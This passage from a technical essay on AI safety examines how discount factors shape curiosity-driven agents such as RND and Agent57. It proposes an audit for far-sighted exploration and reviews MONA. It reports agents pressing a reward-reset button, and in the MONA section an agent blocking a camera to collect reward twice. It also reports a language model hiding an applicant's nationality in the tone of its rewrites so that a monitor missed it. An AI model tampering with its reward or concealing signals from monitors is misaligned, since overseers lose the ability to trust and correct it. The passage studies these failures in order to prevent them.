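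A low γ_I also doesn't confine RND's curiosity to the current game, because the intrinsic return continues past game over. If the game will end in 50 steps and something new lies 30 steps into the next one, that novelty has a weight of 0.99^80, or about 0.45. Dying can even increase the intrinsic reward. In one *Montezuma's Revenge* episode that Burda and colleagues plotted, the bonus peaked at several moments when the agent lost a life. In Agent57 each return stops at game over, so novelty in the next game counts only in designs like RND's.

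A trail of small bonuses can also lead an agent a long way without any long-term planning, as in RND. Crossing a whole level to reach a new room therefore doesn't prove that an agent's curiosity is far-sighted. A test has to distinguish far-sighted curiosity from a series of short-sighted steps.

### A proposed audit

The following procedure is a proposal, and the papers on these agents report no results from anything like it. The procedure suits Agent57 or any other agent that selects among curious policies.

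1. List every arm with its β, its γ and β/(1−γ), the value of a steady bonus of 1 per step. Look for arms that combine a curiosity weight above 0 with a horizon longer than the designer intended. This takes minutes, and it would catch both a free grid and the misprinted discount formula in Agent57's appendix.
2. Log which arm the bandit selects for every episode, with its length, its points and its novelty reward. The evaluator makes far fewer random choices than the actors, so its log is the better record of which policy the agent would use in practice.
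3. Place novelty behind detours of 50, 200 and 1,000 steps and measure how often each arm goes for it.
4. Train again with the bandit off, giving all arms equal shares of play, and repeat the measurement.
5. Cap γ at 0.99 on every arm with β above 0, train again and repeat the measurement. In Agent57 this changes arms 1 to 30, so the designer should add some far-sighted arms with β = 0 to preserve performance on games like *Skiing*.

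The first version of the detour test should use an artificial bonus of fixed size at the end of a route with no other rewards, because a real novelty bonus would fade between trials and would also reward the agent along the way. Suppose the agent can either take 1 point immediately, which ends the episode, or walk to a bonus of 10. It should walk to the bonus when 10·β·γ^d is greater than 1, where d is the length of the detour.

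| Arm | β | γ | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.281 | 0.9947 | 2.15 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 31 | 0.300 | 0.9900 | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| From a free grid | 0.300 | 0.9999 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 2.71 |

Arms 19 and 31 should therefore go for the bonus only when it is 50 steps away, and the free-grid arm should go for it at every distance. Agent57 learns compressed values, which change the numbers but not these choices.

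An arm might also stay away because its network never learned what lies at the end of the route. One check is to replace the bonus with 10 points and see whether arm 0 walks 1,000 steps to collect them. If it doesn't, the test can't detect far-sightedness at that distance. An empty dead end of the same length shows how often arms wander there by chance.

Step 4 also needs a version of the test in which the detour raises the episode's score, because the bandit chooses arms by that score. The designer could put 50 points another 500 steps beyond the bonus. With a detour of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a short-sighted arm discounts those points to about 0.00001 at the fork, but the bandit counts all 50.

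| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The bandit shifts play to far-sighted arms, and no curious arm goes beyond 50 steps | The bandit lengthens the horizon for task reward only |
| A curious arm goes 1,000 steps, and stops doing so under the cap | Its horizon for novelty was too long |
| A short-sighted arm goes 1,000 steps with the bandit on, but not with it off | Selection on whole episodes favours long-run effects |
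| An arm with β = 0 makes the detour | It is seeking points, or information that leads to points |
| A capped arm goes 1,000 steps for real novelty but not for the artificial bonus | A trail of nearer bonuses leads it there |

One training run isn't enough, because Q-learning failed the dilemma test in only a third of runs. An audit of five runs would have a 13 per cent chance of missing a failure that common, and an audit of ten runs would have a 2 per cent chance. The designer should also fix the pass mark before looking at the data and compare it with what a random policy would do. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* pre-registered a label for agents that tamper with their own reward, which required more than one press of a reset button per episode, but a policy that pressed buttons at random would also have met that requirement.

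### A bonus with a fixed ceiling

The cap in step 5 limits how far ahead curiosity counts. A designer could instead limit how much reward it can ever pay. The reward in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, which pays for each fall in a drive V that combines the agent's needs, has such a limit. Over an episode of T steps it adds up to

G = V₀ − (1−γ)·(V₁ + γV₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·V_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)·V_T

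The weights on V₁ to V_T add up to 1, so the total is the starting drive, V₀, minus a weighted average of the later levels. γ affects only the weights. If V can't be negative, the agent can never collect more than V₀, and a bandit that raised γ would not change that limit.

But capping the reward doesn't keep the agent on its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave PPO agents three needs and an extra action that reset all of them to zero. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They could earn at most 0.75 per episode from their needs. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more than that in total, so abandoning the task was never the best policy. Yet the agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with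 the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The best policy would have pressed reset once or twice and then gone to the goal. In a simplified version of the grid, the reset action raised the best policy's return by only 0.012 to 0.048. The agents failed to learn that policy, and their behaviour stayed close to random. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with no needs at all, but only 1 of 20 did with needs that the agent could reset. A penalty of 0.01 per press barely helped (3 of 20), while with a penalty of 0.1 every run solved the task.

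In the later paper, Metoyer tested whether rewards found by automatic search would do better. The search never included a reset action. When agents trained with the chosen reward had one available, their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents trained on task reward alone, and the number of successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Learning collapsed even though the reward these agents collected from their needs stayed within its mathematical limit, averaging 0.637 per episode against a ceiling of 0.640.

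If a bandit might lengthen curiosity's horizon, a bounded bonus is therefore a better safeguard than a short discount, as long as the agent can't reach the counter. However, all of these agents trained with γ = 0.99 and no bandit, so the independence from γ has been proved but not tested experimentally.

### Short-sighted training with approval

A stricter alternative is MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an approval score, which an overseer gives for how useful they expect the action to be, without seeing what it leads to. Any foresight in the agent's training then comes from plans that the overseer understands.

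Farquhar and colleagues tried this on three problems. In one, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. They designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor almost never noticed. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. In another problem, an agent in a grid world could block a camera and collect its reward twice. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more often it learned to do so.

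In one of their experiments, the approval score came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the outcome. The hidden signalling returned, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. Agent57's bandit also scores outcomes from outside a short-sighted learner, although it only selects whole policies, whereas approval trains each action. In both cases, a short horizon in the training rule doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour if something else rewards the agent for results.

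Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version with a sharp cutoff, which counts only rewards from the next M steps. A discount shrinks later rewards but doesn't remove them, so a large enough distant bonus can still outweigh nearby novelty. With a cutoff at 100 steps, a bonus 300 steps away would not count, whatever its size. The cutoff isn't complete protection when M is above 1, because later rewards still shape the actions the agent expects to take within the window.

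There is little later evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares the original team's released results on the camera problem, in which agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated. Heath then replaced perfect approval with a trained classifier. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had trained for about a million. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether imperfect approval is safe.

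MONA is also poorly suited to curiosity. Designers add a novelty bonus because they don't know where the rewards are, but an overseer can approve a long exploration only if they can foresee its value. MONA would suit agents whose exploration a person could sensibly plan, but those agents would miss many of the discoveries that justify a novelty bonus.

### The case for and against discounting

Discounting novelty is worth taking seriously as a safety measure because it doesn't require anyone to judge which plans are bad. At γ_I = 0.99, novelty 1,000 steps away must be about 23,000 times as large as immediate novelty to be worth the same to the agent. The agent will therefore choose almost any nearer reward over a plan whose only payoff is distant information, even if nobody thought to forbid that plan. The discount factor is a single number that anyone reading the code can check. The agent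 keeps its long horizon for the task, and on *Montezuma's Revenge* the short novelty horizon was associated with higher scores.

The main objection is that a low γ_I restrains only curiosity, while a capable agent also has good reason to gather information, gain access or keep its options open whenever these help with its task. The better the agent is at its task, the more of its information-seeking will probably serve the task. A designer worried about long plans in general would have to lower γ_E, and that would make the agent fail on *Skiing*.

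Discounting also removes the incentive for a behaviour without preventing the behaviour itself. Experiments with population-based training show that selection can bring the behaviour back even at γ = 0, far below any discount factor used in RND or Agent57. It is an open question how often weaker forms of selection do this.

A horizon in steps also doesn't measure how much an agent can do in each step. A hundred steps on Atari are seven seconds of joystick movements, but the same discount covers a substantial project if each step is a web request or a reply in a conversation. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step far too small to do unacceptable harm on its own, and the same reasoning applies to all the steps that γ_I gives significant weight, taken together. A designer who relies on discounting should therefore choose γ_I based on what the agent could do within about three effective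 horizons, which hold 95 per cent of the weight. If even a few steps could do serious damage, no useful value of γ_I makes the horizon short enough, and the designer has to limit the actions themselves.
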